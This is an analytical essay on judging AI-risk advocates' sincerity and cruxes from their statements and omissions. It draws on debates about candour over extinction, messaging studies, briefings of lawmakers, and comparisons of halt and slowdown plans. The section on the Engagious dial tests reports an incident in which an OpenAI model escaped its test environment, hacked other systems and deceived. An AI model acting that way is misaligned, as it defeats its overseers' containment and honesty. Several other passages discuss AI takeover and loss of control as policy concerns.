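The campaigners Connor Leahy and Gabe Alfour (2023) attacked Vera's rule in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They had met many people who wanted progress towards AGI to stop but thought this infeasible. These people feared that admitting a belief that sounded extreme would make them less credible when they proposed something more modest, so they spoke tactically while avoiding outright lies. Leahy and Alfour replied that hiding one's beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things" is lying, whatever the speaker intends. This definition is much broader than the traditional one.

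Leahy and Alfour's main example was support for responsible scaling policies, company rules that tie safeguards to what an AI model can do. They said that many safety researchers endorsed these policies loudly while privately believing that, in a saner world, all progress towards AGI would already have stopped. As a result, people kept telling Leahy and Alfour that they were in the minority and that most of the AI safety community saw an acceptable way to carry on. On their account, everyone who stays silent makes it harder for the next person to speak, so the limits of respectable opinion are maintained largely by people who feel trapped by them.

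Leahy and Alfour thought people should be honest even when honesty seems to increase the danger, partly because tactical silence has more unintended consequences than people expect. They admitted that candid people would suffer in the short term. They also accused people who stay silent of "lying for personal gain", since silence helps them keep their influence. One commenter who agreed with most of the essay rejected this, arguing that someone who wants influence to secure a good future for everyone isn't seeking personal gain in the usual sense.

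Nate Soares made a more practical argument in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He thinks listeners pick up on embarrassment, so an advocate who treats concern about extinction as shameful teaches others to see it that way. He described a dinner where he had encouraged the guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries, and that superintelligence might start to wipe out humanity in as little as three years.

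Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* online to accompany their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They give four reasons for answering no:

- People are good at spotting dishonesty. Arguments about an issue that the speaker considers secondary tend to sound slightly wrong, and listeners conclude that the speaker is confused or hiding something.
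- Hiding the belief is probably unnecessary, because officials have responded better to frank talk about superintelligence than to substitutes such as deepfakes.
- Measures against deepfakes or terrorists would not stop companies from building superintelligence.
- There may be too little time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to the main one.

They also claim no expertise in politics. Their evidence for the second reason appears to include the same dinner, so an analyst should count it only once.

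### The case for selective speech

Several people who replied to Leahy and Alfour denied that recommending a second-best policy hides anything. One compared it to campaigning for partial cuts in nuclear weapons without adding that world peace would be better. Another, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Leahy and Alfour's essay, imagined someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it is more likely to pass. That would be dishonest only if the campaigner elsewhere misrepresented the preference for $20.

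The commenter who made the nuclear comparison also gave rough estimates of the risk of catastrophe under different policies, but warned that the estimates were "not well considered".

| Policy | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Overall estimate, with no particular policy assumed | 35% |
| The president orders a pause in building larger AI models in 2024 | 25% |
| Congress creates a good regulator in 2024 that requires something like responsible scaling policies | 5% |
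| Countries jointly pause all AI-related progress, including chip-making, for ten years or more | 3% |

Someone with these estimates could sincerely prefer the regulator to a simple pause. They would agree that a full international halt was slightly safer but might see little point in campaigning for it. Leahy and Alfour would be wrong to treat this person's support for scaling policies as a way of hiding their real views. Another commenter doubted that such policies would make companies stop in time. The two disagree about how well the policies work, and neither has to be hiding anything.

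Some beliefs are also hard to explain fairly to officials. One person who replied to Soares put the chance of disaster nearer 25% than 90%, and was reluctant to say "this is ridiculous and should stop" because a movement to stop AI might make many possible futures much worse. The commenter compared this to Iranian leftists calling for the end of the Shah's regime without knowing what would replace it. A blunt demand would have left out that worry, and most officials don't have time to hear the longer explanation this person needed to give to be candid.

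A commenter who had interviewed people in or near AI policy for a grant evaluation described how newcomers can "poison the well". Some enthusiastic amateurs meet congressional staff, reveal that they don't understand the politics, and propose a licensing scheme. The staff are polite but dismiss them as unserious. When an experienced group proposes something similar six months later, the staff already associate the idea with fools. Officials also judge a proposal partly by who supports it, because they need a coalition to pass anything. An adviser who talks about superintelligence may therefore damage their allies' work as well as their own.

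The same commenter thought this effect was real but disliked that it leads experienced advocates to pressure others to keep quiet too. If they all stay within the limits of respectable opinion, those limits may never move. This supports Leahy and Alfour's complaint. It also gives an analyst another reason not to infer disbelief from silence, because a silent adviser may be protecting a coalition whose other members object to the subject.

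Advocates can also have good reasons to start from what their listeners already believe. A researcher who posts as Buck told Soares that people are more comfortable when a speaker understands their state of mind. If a speaker treats a contentious claim as obvious, listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots and feel unable to ask for reasons. Buck still thinks someone who is asked about AI doom should state their concerns plainly, while showing which ones they expect to be harder to accept. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* similarly advises people to start with shared values, listen first and point to real incidents, but it also recommends replacing the phrase "existential risk" with the plainer "human extinction".

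### Withholding and deceiving

Nobody can disclose everything. One commenter on Leahy and Alfour's essay takes iron supplements once a week and doesn't mention it in brief conversations, so most people wrongly assume the commenter takes none. By the essay's definition this would be a lie, though it would wrong nobody. The commenter appealed to the philosopher Paul Grice, who studied how listeners draw conclusions from what speakers choose to say. We expect speakers to mention what matters to the conversation, and iron supplements rarely matter. The danger of extinction plainly matters to a plan for superintelligence, so this objection narrows Leahy and Alfour's definition without refuting their main complaint.

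The commenter who had interviewed policy workers thought many of them warned officials that terrorists could use AI to design biological weapons, but were more worried about AI taking over. The commenter didn't consider the warning a lie, because the workers did believe in the danger from weapons. But the commenter thought they would be lying if an official asked them directly about a takeover and they implied that the risk was lower than they believed.

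This test is harder to apply than it sounds. At a Senate hearing, Senator Gary Peters asked Jason Matheny, then head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, what risk artificial general intelligence posed and how likely it was to matter soon. Matheny answered "I don't know", called it a really difficult question, and moved on to measures that would help either way. One commenter said the answer didn't accurately reflect Matheny's beliefs, while another thought it was a stretch to call it a lie. A person can honestly not know how large a risk is and still be very worried about it. So we can't infer from the answer that Matheny thought the risk was small, or that he was hiding a belief that it was large.

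### The dispute over SB 1047

SB 1047 was a California bill that, roughly, would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised people working on it to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for stronger rules. They didn't take the advice. The legislature weakened the bill before passing it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

One of the drafters, a friend of Soares, thought this showed the advice was wrong, because a slightly milder bill might have become law. Soares drew the opposite conclusion. Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance had described AI regulation as a burden on innovation or a gift to established companies, which suggested to him that politicians had not understood that the issue was extinction. He also thought a bill requiring annual reports was a strange response to a threat to everyone's life, and that people would notice.

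Buck asked whose vote or signature a stronger bill would have won. The AI companies and investors who lobbied against SB 1047 would have had more to attack, and he thought that even the mild version would have reduced the risk of AI taking over. Soares replied that he remembered expecting a blunter bill to be less likely to pass but better for public debate, though he admitted that this memory might be hindsight. So the two men were partly measuring success differently. Soares also conceded that the veto was consistent with both his view and his friend's, so it didn't show which was right.

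Soares says the bill contained at most a faint allusion to extinction, but an analyst can learn little from that omission about what its drafters believed. Buck says the people he knows who worked on it would readily call it ridiculous that companies face no constraints aimed at extreme risks. Someone who read only the bill could miss this and conclude that its drafters saw AI as an ordinary industry that needed documentation requirements.

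### Which approach persuades people?

Experiments on whether talk of extinction persuades people have had mixed results, so sincere authors can reasonably raise the subject or avoid it. If the experiments had clearly shown that such talk persuades, an author who avoided the subject would need a reason other than persuasion.

The largest test gives writers a reason to be selective about which concerns they mention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages on six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, and was worst or second worst in most demographic groups.

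This method ranks messages against one another but doesn't show whether any of them changed a belief or led to action. The message that people like least could still persuade some of them. In focus groups, the researchers also found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action. A campaigner who had spent about a year at the protest group PauseAI reported a similar problem in reply to Soares. The group had hoped to recruit people through other complaints about AI and persuade them to worry about extinction later. The organisers of an 80,000-member Facebook group for artists opposed to generative AI agreed to share PauseAI's material, but this attracted nobody.

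Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that a real incident persuaded people more than warnings from the heads of AI companies. The political consultancy ran focus groups in July and August 2026 in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts as they listened. The July script cited warnings about catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The August script described a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Both groups then found catastrophic risks much more plausible.

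Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" but gives no sample sizes or scores. It also changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, for example by acknowledging that the danger sounded like science fiction, so the incident may not explain all of the improvement. Both sides can find support in these results. The most successful script mentioned catastrophe, but only after jobs, children and privacy. In July, participants had supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. An author who wants only those policies could therefore leave out extinction without losing much support. But Soares wants the world to stop building superintelligence, and it is hard to see how he could ask for that without mentioning extinction.

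Soares has also tested his own approach. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard event where Soares gave a talk and Kestin then raised counterarguments in a discussion. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people didn't change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

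| How much they already knew about the subject | People | Share who raised their estimate | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | −4 |

(One other person had heard nothing about it before.) The result suggests that a blunt talk can change newcomers' views, but these people had chosen to attend an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their typical estimate was already about 50% before the talk, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, though the survey was anonymous. Kestin and Soares also had no second audience that heard a milder talk, so they couldn't compare the two approaches. A pilot study described in *Effective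 AI Outreach* found that short explainers increased concern about AI and support for regulation among 100 participants.

Endorsements of Soares and Yudkowsky's book suggest that blunt authors can get a respectful hearing from people who disagree with them. Soares and Yudkowsky approached seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one had no time, and one, the retired general Jack Shanahan, gave it qualified support. Shanahan doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction but thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration. Soares found these responses much better than he had expected, but he also reports that most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment.

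### Briefing legislators

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, has tried being candid with politicians. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes her meetings with British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. One in three of those she met supported a statement that mentioned extinction, though people had told ControlAI that lawmakers never would.

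*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, reports that the total had reached 125 by May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. They calculate that about 48.5% of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. They also found that ControlAI had recruited unusually fast for its size compared with eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, a climate group, had 246 parliamentarians after five and a half years. Both authors disclose that they belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* counts more than 200 parliamentarians briefed in little more than a year, some outside Britain.

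These figures refute the prediction that no lawmaker would sign, but they don't show that candour works better than selective speech. The 125 supporters are about 8.9% of British parliamentarians, which implies a total of roughly 1,400, so 160 meetings would reach only about one in nine. Those who accept an invitation to discuss the dangers of AI are probably more worried or more curious than those who ignore it. ControlAI also didn't give some of the willing lawmakers a milder briefing for comparison, and the eight other campaigns can't provide that comparison because none of them was about AI.

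Politeness makes the meetings harder to interpret. García Martínez notes that parliamentarians won't tell a visitor that they found a briefing stupid, so she looks for actions such as signing the statement or introducing a colleague. This is sensible, but the wording of the statement matters too. Its first sentence says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads *have stated* that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, which is true whether or not the signatory agrees with them. The signatory also accepts that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. A lawmaker could sign this without expecting anything like extinction.

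ControlAI's own methods fall between Omar's rule and Vera's. García Martínez tells advocates that hiding a belief that humanity might die out helps nobody. But she starts by showing lawmakers the experts' statement and its famous signatories. If she opened with "AI poses an extinction risk", they would ask how, and she would have to prove it on her own authority. The British statement also asks for less than ControlAI wants. In the United States, where Leahy leads its work, ControlAI tells members of Congress that the world needs to ban superintelligence altogether. By Leahy and Alfour's standard, the smaller British request is acceptable only because ControlAI states its larger aim openly elsewhere.

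### How to find out an author's norm

Some authors state their rule for what may be left out. The rule has to be specific enough that we could catch them breaking it. Vera and Omar would both say they try to be honest, so we can't use that claim to tell them apart. García Martínez's advice about extinction is specific enough, and so is Amodei's explanation that he avoids a science-fiction tone.

Writers' later corrections can also show what they had left out. The commenter who compared AI campaigners to Iranian leftists agreed, later in the same discussion, that it was easy to make continued AI development sound like one's real preference. The commenter had sometimes done this and now tried to say more consistently "obviously I wish people just wouldn't do this". A moderator of the site also regretted having been too cautious. What these two left out before they changed their minds is therefore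 weak evidence of what they believed, and what they leave out afterwards is stronger evidence.

Uncomfortable beliefs are worth looking for in places with few readers, such as replies to other people's posts. The table of risks above comes from one such reply. In another reply to Leahy and Alfour, someone who opposed asking governments for a general pause volunteered that they would "absolutely press" a magic button that stopped all progress towards AGI for 50 years. They saw no need for everyone to say this publicly. Authors who write such things in obscure places probably think it fair to omit them from a plan, but are not trying to keep them secret. If the belief is missing there too, it becomes more likely that they don't hold it. However, readers of these discussions tend to respect people who take extinction seriously, so an author risks much less by expressing that concern there than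 in a ministry.

Authors may also say what they left out of a plan, as the *AI 2040* team did with the future of space. When authors list their omissions, readers can infer more from their silence on anything not listed. Vera could add a sentence to the ministry's version saying that it doesn't discuss whether governments could control a superintelligence, and that she has written about this elsewhere. She would lose a little of the minister's attention, but nobody could take her silence on the question to mean she is confident that governments could keep control.

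The analyst should also check whether the author was free to choose the wording. The co-author of a report written mostly in 2023 told Soares that words like "extinction", and even "AGI", had met heavy resistance behind the scenes. The co-author said that this had changed by 2025 and that whole government offices then took AGI seriously. An official document from 2023 may therefore omit "extinction" because of an editor's norm, while the same omission in 2025 is more likely to be the author's own choice.

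### Applying the test to Soares and Christiano

Soares has stated his rule clearly, and he follows it in a book title, in public talks and in meetings with officials. If he published a plan that discussed only espionage, we should suspect that he had changed his mind about extinction or that somebody else had edited the text. But his rule covers only what he sees as the central danger. He and Yudkowsky call job loss and bioterrorism real issues in their own right, so leaving them out of a speech isn't evidence that he dismisses them.

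Soares's rule also makes his tone less informative about his beliefs than it seems. He advises people who lean towards a 90% chance of doom not to sound hesitant just because others say 25%, and to talk instead about how reckless the situation is. People who follow this advice will sound equally certain even if their estimates of the risk are quite different, so an analyst who wants to know Soares's probability should look for a number he has stated.

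Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, helped develop responsible scaling policies. Leahy and Alfour called his silence about stopping AI "the loudest". He replied that he had never hidden his views and generally aims to answer questions honestly. He had written a short explanation of his position the week before because several people had asked for one. He doesn't promise to put every belief into every document, so if he supports scaling policies in a text without mentioning slower development, that is weak evidence that he opposes slowing down.

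He doesn't oppose slowing AI development. In his reply he says he often points out that the risk of catastrophe would be lower if the world could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly. He usually adds that this would be costly and politically difficult, so he expects it to require clearer evidence of danger. An analyst who took his support for scaling policies at face value would miss his belief that a slowdown would reduce the risk, and one who assumed he secretly wanted an immediate halt would miss his belief that a slowdown would require clearer evidence. The clarity of that evidence is therefore one of his cruxes, which a reader could learn only by asking him or by finding his reply to someone who had.

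## Revising the list of cruxes and avoiding the common errors

Christiano's readers learned one of his cruxes from a reply to his critics. An analyst who finds a statement like that has to decide how much to revise the existing list. Keeping a short record for each belief makes these decisions more consistent.

### The crux record

For each apparent crux, the analyst writes down:

1. the sentence that suggests the author holds the belief, or the place where such a sentence is missing;
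2. whether the intended reader would have demanded that sentence anyway;
3. what the author says about the subject elsewhere;
4. any costly act that bears on it;
5. the probability that the author holds the belief;
6. the probability that the recommendation depends on the belief, if the author holds it.

Here are two entries for Vera. The percentages are the analyst's estimates.

| | "Foreign theft of AI models is a serious danger" | "Alignment is hard" |
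|---|---|---|
| Sentence that suggests it | The first page of the ministry's version | None in the ministry's version |
| Would the ministry have demanded it anyway? | Yes | No, officials would rather not read it |
| What Vera says elsewhere | She tells a trade union the same | She calls alignment very hard in a newspaper article |
| Costly act | None known | She published the article although it might lose her the ministry's support |
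| Chance that she believes it | 90% | 76% |
| Chance that the cap depends on it, if she does | 20% | 85% |
| Chance that it is a crux | 18% | 65% |

The last row is the product of the two rows above it. Vera is more likely to believe that theft is serious than that alignment is hard, but alignment belongs higher on the list. An analyst who kept only one number for each belief would probably have put theft first.

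Evidence that Vera holds a belief often doesn't show whether her recommendation depends on it. To find that out, the analyst needs to know what she would recommend if theft became impossible. She may have answered that question in an interview. If not, the analyst can count the separate arguments she gives for the cap, since each additional argument makes her recommendation less dependent on any one belief. The analyst can also check whether she changed her advice the last time circumstances changed.

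### Combining two pieces of evidence

The 76% for alignment comes from two likelihood ratios. The analyst starts at even odds. Vera's silence in the ministry's version has the same ratio as before, 0.7/0.9. Suppose that an author who thinks alignment is hard is also four times as likely as one who doesn't to publish the newspaper article. The odds are then

1 × (0.7/0.9) × 4 ≈ 3.1

or about 76%. The article alone would have raised the estimate to 80%.

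This multiplication is correct only if the article would be equally strong evidence whether or not Vera had been silent elsewhere. It wouldn't be if the silence and the article both came from one decision about communications. Suppose an adviser planned the two texts together, checked that the minister wouldn't mind, and kept alignment out of the ministry's version but put it in a newspaper whose readers admire people who worry about it. An author who thought alignment was easy might take the same advice. If 60% of believers and 40% of non-believers with this strategy would publish the article, its ratio is only 1.5. The combined odds are then about 1.2 to 1, a probability of about 54%.

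The article and Vera's silence were parts of the same strategy, but by using a ratio of 4, the analyst treated the article as a risk she took despite her silence. An analyst can avoid this error by asking, before multiplying, whether one meeting could have produced both pieces of evidence.

### A proposal whose authors state their assumptions

An analyst can try the record on three real plans. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that rival governments deter one another from racing to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project wants the verified slowdown described in *AI 2040: Plan A*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares and Yudkowsky work, wants a halt.

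Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out the Institute's proposal. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. It would work as follows:

- The coalition bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitors those above 10²². The limit is low, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many.
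- Governments track down existing AI chips. Anyone with computing power worth more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to keep it in a monitored facility.
- Governments ban research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or the agreement harder to verify.
- If a country tries to build superintelligence anyway, the others begin with diplomacy and sanctions and can escalate to disrupting the project.

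Scher and colleagues suggest that the halt might end once alignment researchers have succeeded for years, experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse are in place.

Scher and colleagues explain which beliefs set them apart from other planners and answer objections to their plan. One objection is that AI systems could do the alignment research themselves during a short pause. They accept that this might work if companies acted far more cautiously than they do now. But they think early AGIs may be unable to solve the problem quickly, or may not be trustworthy enough to try, and they call relying on this an irresponsible gamble. Another objection is that governments could stop later. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous. They also doubt that one country can do much alone, because an American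 pause might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

Scher and colleagues begin with Soares and Yudkowsky's claim that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. They then openly reframe the question, asking how governments should respond if the chance were "only" 10%, and they return to that figure throughout. Many experts accept something like 10%, so the argument starts from a premise that its readers already hold. An analyst shouldn't record 10% as Scher and colleagues' own estimate.

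They say that a 10% chance of extinction is enough to justify the halt, so if we take them at their word, their case doesn't depend on extinction being likely. But people who think the danger is much greater have never had to decide whether they would give up decades of progress over a 10% risk, so it would be unwise to treat the threshold as settled just because they state it.

 

Their main crux is more likely the belief that a short pause, in which AI systems do much of the research, would not be enough. They state it plainly, and most of the plan's severity follows from it.

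### Comparing the three plans

*Plan A* has six authors, and their beliefs about alignment differ widely. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, collects their individual estimates from the plan and its supplements. In a scenario with no China deal, where the leading company spends only a few months of its lead on safety, Larsen and Kokotajlo put the risk of an AI takeover at roughly 70%, Lifland and Dean at about 50%, Halstead at about a third, and Greenblatt at about 20%. All six endorse the same recommendation, so a person can support it without thinking alignment is extremely hard. Greenblatt (2025) had already published estimates for a similar set of plans, from a 7% risk with strong international cooperation to 75% with almost no dedicated safety effort. His crux may be how much a longer slowdown would reduce the risk.

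The most useful outside evidence for *Superintelligence Strategy* is an interview transcript, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), in which Hendrycks explains why he opposes a national project to build superintelligence. He says that neither the United States nor China can count on a substantial lead, that nobody could keep such a project secret, and that it would be extremely escalatory. Because he gives three separate arguments, he would probably still oppose the project if one of them failed.

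| | *Superintelligence Strategy* | *AI 2040: Plan A* | The Institute's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Hendrycks thinks AGI could arrive within a few years | Superintelligence arrives in 2030 without a deal; this was Larsen's median, and Kokotajlo expects it sooner | A few more years of progress might be enough; cites experts' medians of 2028 to 2033 for automated AI research |
| Alignment difficulty | Rapid self-improvement could escape control | Hard enough to need years, but AI systems can do much of the work | Companies are not on track to solve it, and AI systems may not be able to help safely |
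| US–China cooperation | Deterrence works without trust; joint development might come much later | A verified deal is possible but may not last | A verified halt is possible once leaders understand the danger |

*Plan A* and the Institute's agreement still disagree after we allow for their different readers. Both groups say openly whether they would rely on AI systems for alignment research. They also differ on how long to wait. Lifland gives a slowdown deal a roughly 35–40% chance of collapsing or being badly weakened within five years, so he wants to get useful research out of better AI systems while the deal lasts. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander cites precedents such as the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years. Scher and colleagues also admit that their agreement might fail, but they think building more capable AI is more dangerous.

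These beliefs are probably cruxes. According to Hamamoto, *Plan A* says that the choice between its plan and a shutdown depends on how durable a deal would be and how hard alignment is. Lifland has said that a halt might be the better plan if a deal were very unlikely to decay. Kokotajlo and Larsen gave feedback on the Institute's proposal, so the two groups are unlikely to disagree merely because they haven't heard each other's arguments.

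The plans disagree less about timelines than they seem to, because 2040 is a target and people behind all three plans think AI could far surpass humans within years if nobody intervenes. They also disagree less about alignment, at least in Hendrycks's case. His paper's military language makes him sound less worried than Scher and colleagues, but he told Frazier that the three most-cited AI researchers all think people might lose control of AI that improves itself.

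Even on cooperation, *Plan A* and *Superintelligence Strategy* differ less than they appear to. Hendrycks speaks approvingly of the Open Skies Treaty, under which rival countries allowed inspections, and Zvi describes *Plan A*'s threat to destroy data centres as a version of the deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*. But Hendrycks doesn't expect companies to halt voluntarily. His Lawfare interview is only modest evidence that he would say this to any audience, because Lawfare's audience is also interested in national security.

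The same interview weakens another entry. The paper presents mutual sabotage as a situation that already exists, but in the interview, later that month, Hendrycks said he was describing where the world might be in the future and wasn't claiming China was already discussing it. An analyst should therefore lower the probability that he thinks deterrence is already working. His recommendation hardly depends on this, since he wants governments to strengthen deterrence either way.

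Some entries have to stay blank. We can't tell from the paper whether Hendrycks would prefer a verified halt if officials were willing to consider one, or how worried Schmidt and Wang are about alignment compared with China. We also can't tell which of the Institute's four authors would accept a five-year pause if they came to believe the risk was 10%.

Sorting authors by their main fear would hide much of this. Behrens, Alfour and Miotti distinguish several doctrines about advanced AI, including dominance, in which whoever builds it first can overpower everyone else, and extinction, in which humanity loses control of it. Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on both, because each gives a rival state a reason to intervene.

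### Common errors

| Error | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reading silence as disbelief | The only evidence is a missing or very short passage | Estimate how often a believer would have left it out for this reader |
| Treating a motive to persuade as proof of insincerity | The reasoning stops at "they would say that" | Use a ratio of 1 and leave the estimate where it was |
| Mistaking a change of mind for tailoring | The statements differ in date as well as in audience | Put the statements in order of date |
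| Giving co-authors one belief | One number follows the words "the authors think" | Keep a record for each author and note who had the final say |
| Mistaking a difference in definitions for one in belief | The dispute is about a word, such as "AGI" | Restate both views as predictions about a specific event |
| Forgetting that institutions attract believers | The analyst explains a convenient view by the person's salary | Find out what the person thought before joining |
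| Holding a suspicion that no evidence could remove | Both speaking and keeping quiet count as guilt | Write down in advance what would reduce the suspicion |

Scher and colleagues write that concerns about misalignment and AI takeover are the main reason for the halt they propose. But they spend much more space on chips and inspections than on alignment, so an analyst who judged by length would wrongly conclude that alignment worries them less than verification. They assume that governments need to know how a halt would work. They say the difficulty of alignment is not their document's central focus, and refer readers elsewhere for a fuller case that it is hard.

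A motive to persuade makes a statement less informative, but it doesn't turn the statement into evidence for the opposite. The Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm tells policymakers that carrying out *Superintelligence Strategy* would help "to ensure U.S. leadership". Almost any group lobbying Washington would say this, so it barely changes the estimated probability that the campaigners care about American leadership. It would lower that probability only if people who care about American leadership were *less* likely to mention it than people who don't. Meanwhile, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* told general readers that a state which lost control of a superintelligence could undermine the security of every state.

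In *Plan A*, serious regulation begins with an international deal. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Hamamoto reports, Kokotajlo instead recommended more transparency and limits on the computing power that companies devote to AI research. He had probably changed his mind before the hearing, since he told Lawfare in early August that he might regret putting the deal first, though he may also have chosen proposals that the senators could act on. An analyst who missed that remark could easily conclude that he had dropped China to please them.

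News stories about *Plan A* tend to lead with Kokotajlo, but Larsen started the project and had the final say. Hamamoto's article at first presented Kokotajlo as the lead author and was later corrected. Alexander wrote part of the plan but isn't listed as an author, partly because he contributed less than he had to *AI 2027* and partly because he wanted to discuss the plan more freely without causing public-relations trouble for the team. His jokes and doubts therefore belong in a separate record from the listed authors' views.

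People who expect the same events can still disagree because they define terms differently. Hendrycks uses "superintelligence" only for AI vastly better than the world's experts at virtually everything, while Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it means AI better than the best humans at everything, as well as faster and cheaper. If both men expected the same progress, Hendrycks would give the later date. Kokotajlo calls "AGI" a deliberately vague term, so comparing two people's dates for it is even riskier.

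The odds that governments will adopt *Plan A* present a similar problem. Rodriguez and Cox report 5–20% for the plan "or something like it", while Hamamoto reports 3–15% from the supplements. The authors may have become more pessimistic, or the lower range may be for a narrower version of the plan. An analyst should find out which before recording a disagreement.

Institutions also select people who already agree with them. Suppose one AI researcher in ten believes that a careful company has to stay at the frontier, and such a company hires only from that tenth. Every employee would then hold the view that suits the company, though none adopted it for the salary. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute probably also attracts people who already think alignment is very hard. Their agreement is evidence that they are sincere, but four colleagues who joined because they agreed don't provide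 four independent reasons to think they are right.

A suspicion that no evidence could remove breaks the rules of probability. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a chief executive is insincere about the danger of AI, and that 80% of insincere executives would warn of extinction, compared with 60% of sincere ones. A warning then raises the suspicion to 57%, but silence must lower it to 33%. An analyst who would have treated silence as evidence of a cover-up can't also treat the warning as evidence of a sales trick.

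### Are warnings of extinction marketing?

Critics often say that AI companies warn of extinction to make their products sound powerful. This claim may mean that company leaders don't believe the warnings, or only that they have noticed the warnings help sales. Insincerity requires stronger evidence, because sincere warnings can also help sales.

The companies' conduct is the strongest evidence for insincerity. Amodei, Altman and Musk have all described AI as a danger to civilisation, and all three run companies trying to build more powerful AI. In his Senate testimony, Kokotajlo cited estimates that the leading companies spend around half their computing power on AI research and development. Most people who thought their product had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe would stop making it. The warnings also don't seem to hurt the companies much, since investors bought Anthropic's shares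 eagerly after reading its prospectus.

The strongest evidence that warnings about AI are sincere comes from people who had nothing to sell. Scher and colleagues quote a February 2015 blog post in which Altman called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He and his co-founders didn't announce OpenAI until that December. In 2023, Yoshua Bengio, an academic and a pioneer of modern AI, put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. In a survey that year of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

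Musk has indicated that he takes part in building superintelligence because others would build it without him. This belief is convenient for him, but even Scher and colleagues, who want to stop the companies building it, accept that those leaders who worry about catastrophe face a collective action problem, in which nobody gains much safety by stopping alone.

More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have since asked the American government to support an international effort to control the pace of AI development. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed the request. These endorsements are weak evidence of what the companies believe, because a company risks little by welcoming a slowdown that governments may never arrange. The signatures are somewhat better evidence of what the employees believe, since a slowdown could reduce the value of their shares.

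A rough calculation for Altman shows how much the marketing motive can explain. We start with the survey's 38% as the probability that he takes the danger seriously, and we give every warning he has made since founding OpenAI a likelihood ratio of 1, so they don't change the estimate. If a believer was five times as likely as a non-believer to write the 2015 post, the estimate rises to about 75%. If a believer is half as likely as a non-believer to keep running an AI company, it falls to about 60%. These ratios are guesses, and a reader who found his conduct more damning would get a lower figure. But even without those warnings, we have no good reason to be confident that he is insincere.

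Companies probably choose when and how to issue some warnings with customers and investors in mind. The more serious charge is that they don't believe the warnings, and private messages in which their leaders dismissed the danger would be strong evidence for it. An analyst who makes that charge should be able to say what evidence would count against it.

### When the author's beliefs matter

A reader can often judge an argument without knowing whether its author believes it. Scher and colleagues want to ban some AI research because better algorithms cut the operations needed to train a model of a given ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations now would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years. That is below the level at which the coalition would monitor training at all, so limits on computing power would fail unless governments kept lowering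 them or slowed the research. Anyone can check the arithmetic and look for evidence about the factor of three, even if Scher and colleagues secretly want the ban for some other reason.

Authors' beliefs matter more when readers can't check the evidence. In March 2025 Hendrycks told Frazier that AI was improving quickly "behind the scenes". Hendrycks advises xAI, so he may have known things that his listeners didn't, but they had to decide whether he was reporting what he knew or encouraging officials to hurry. Readers face the same problem when a company bases a forecast on unreleased models. They need to know that the forecaster is sincere and that the private information is reliable.

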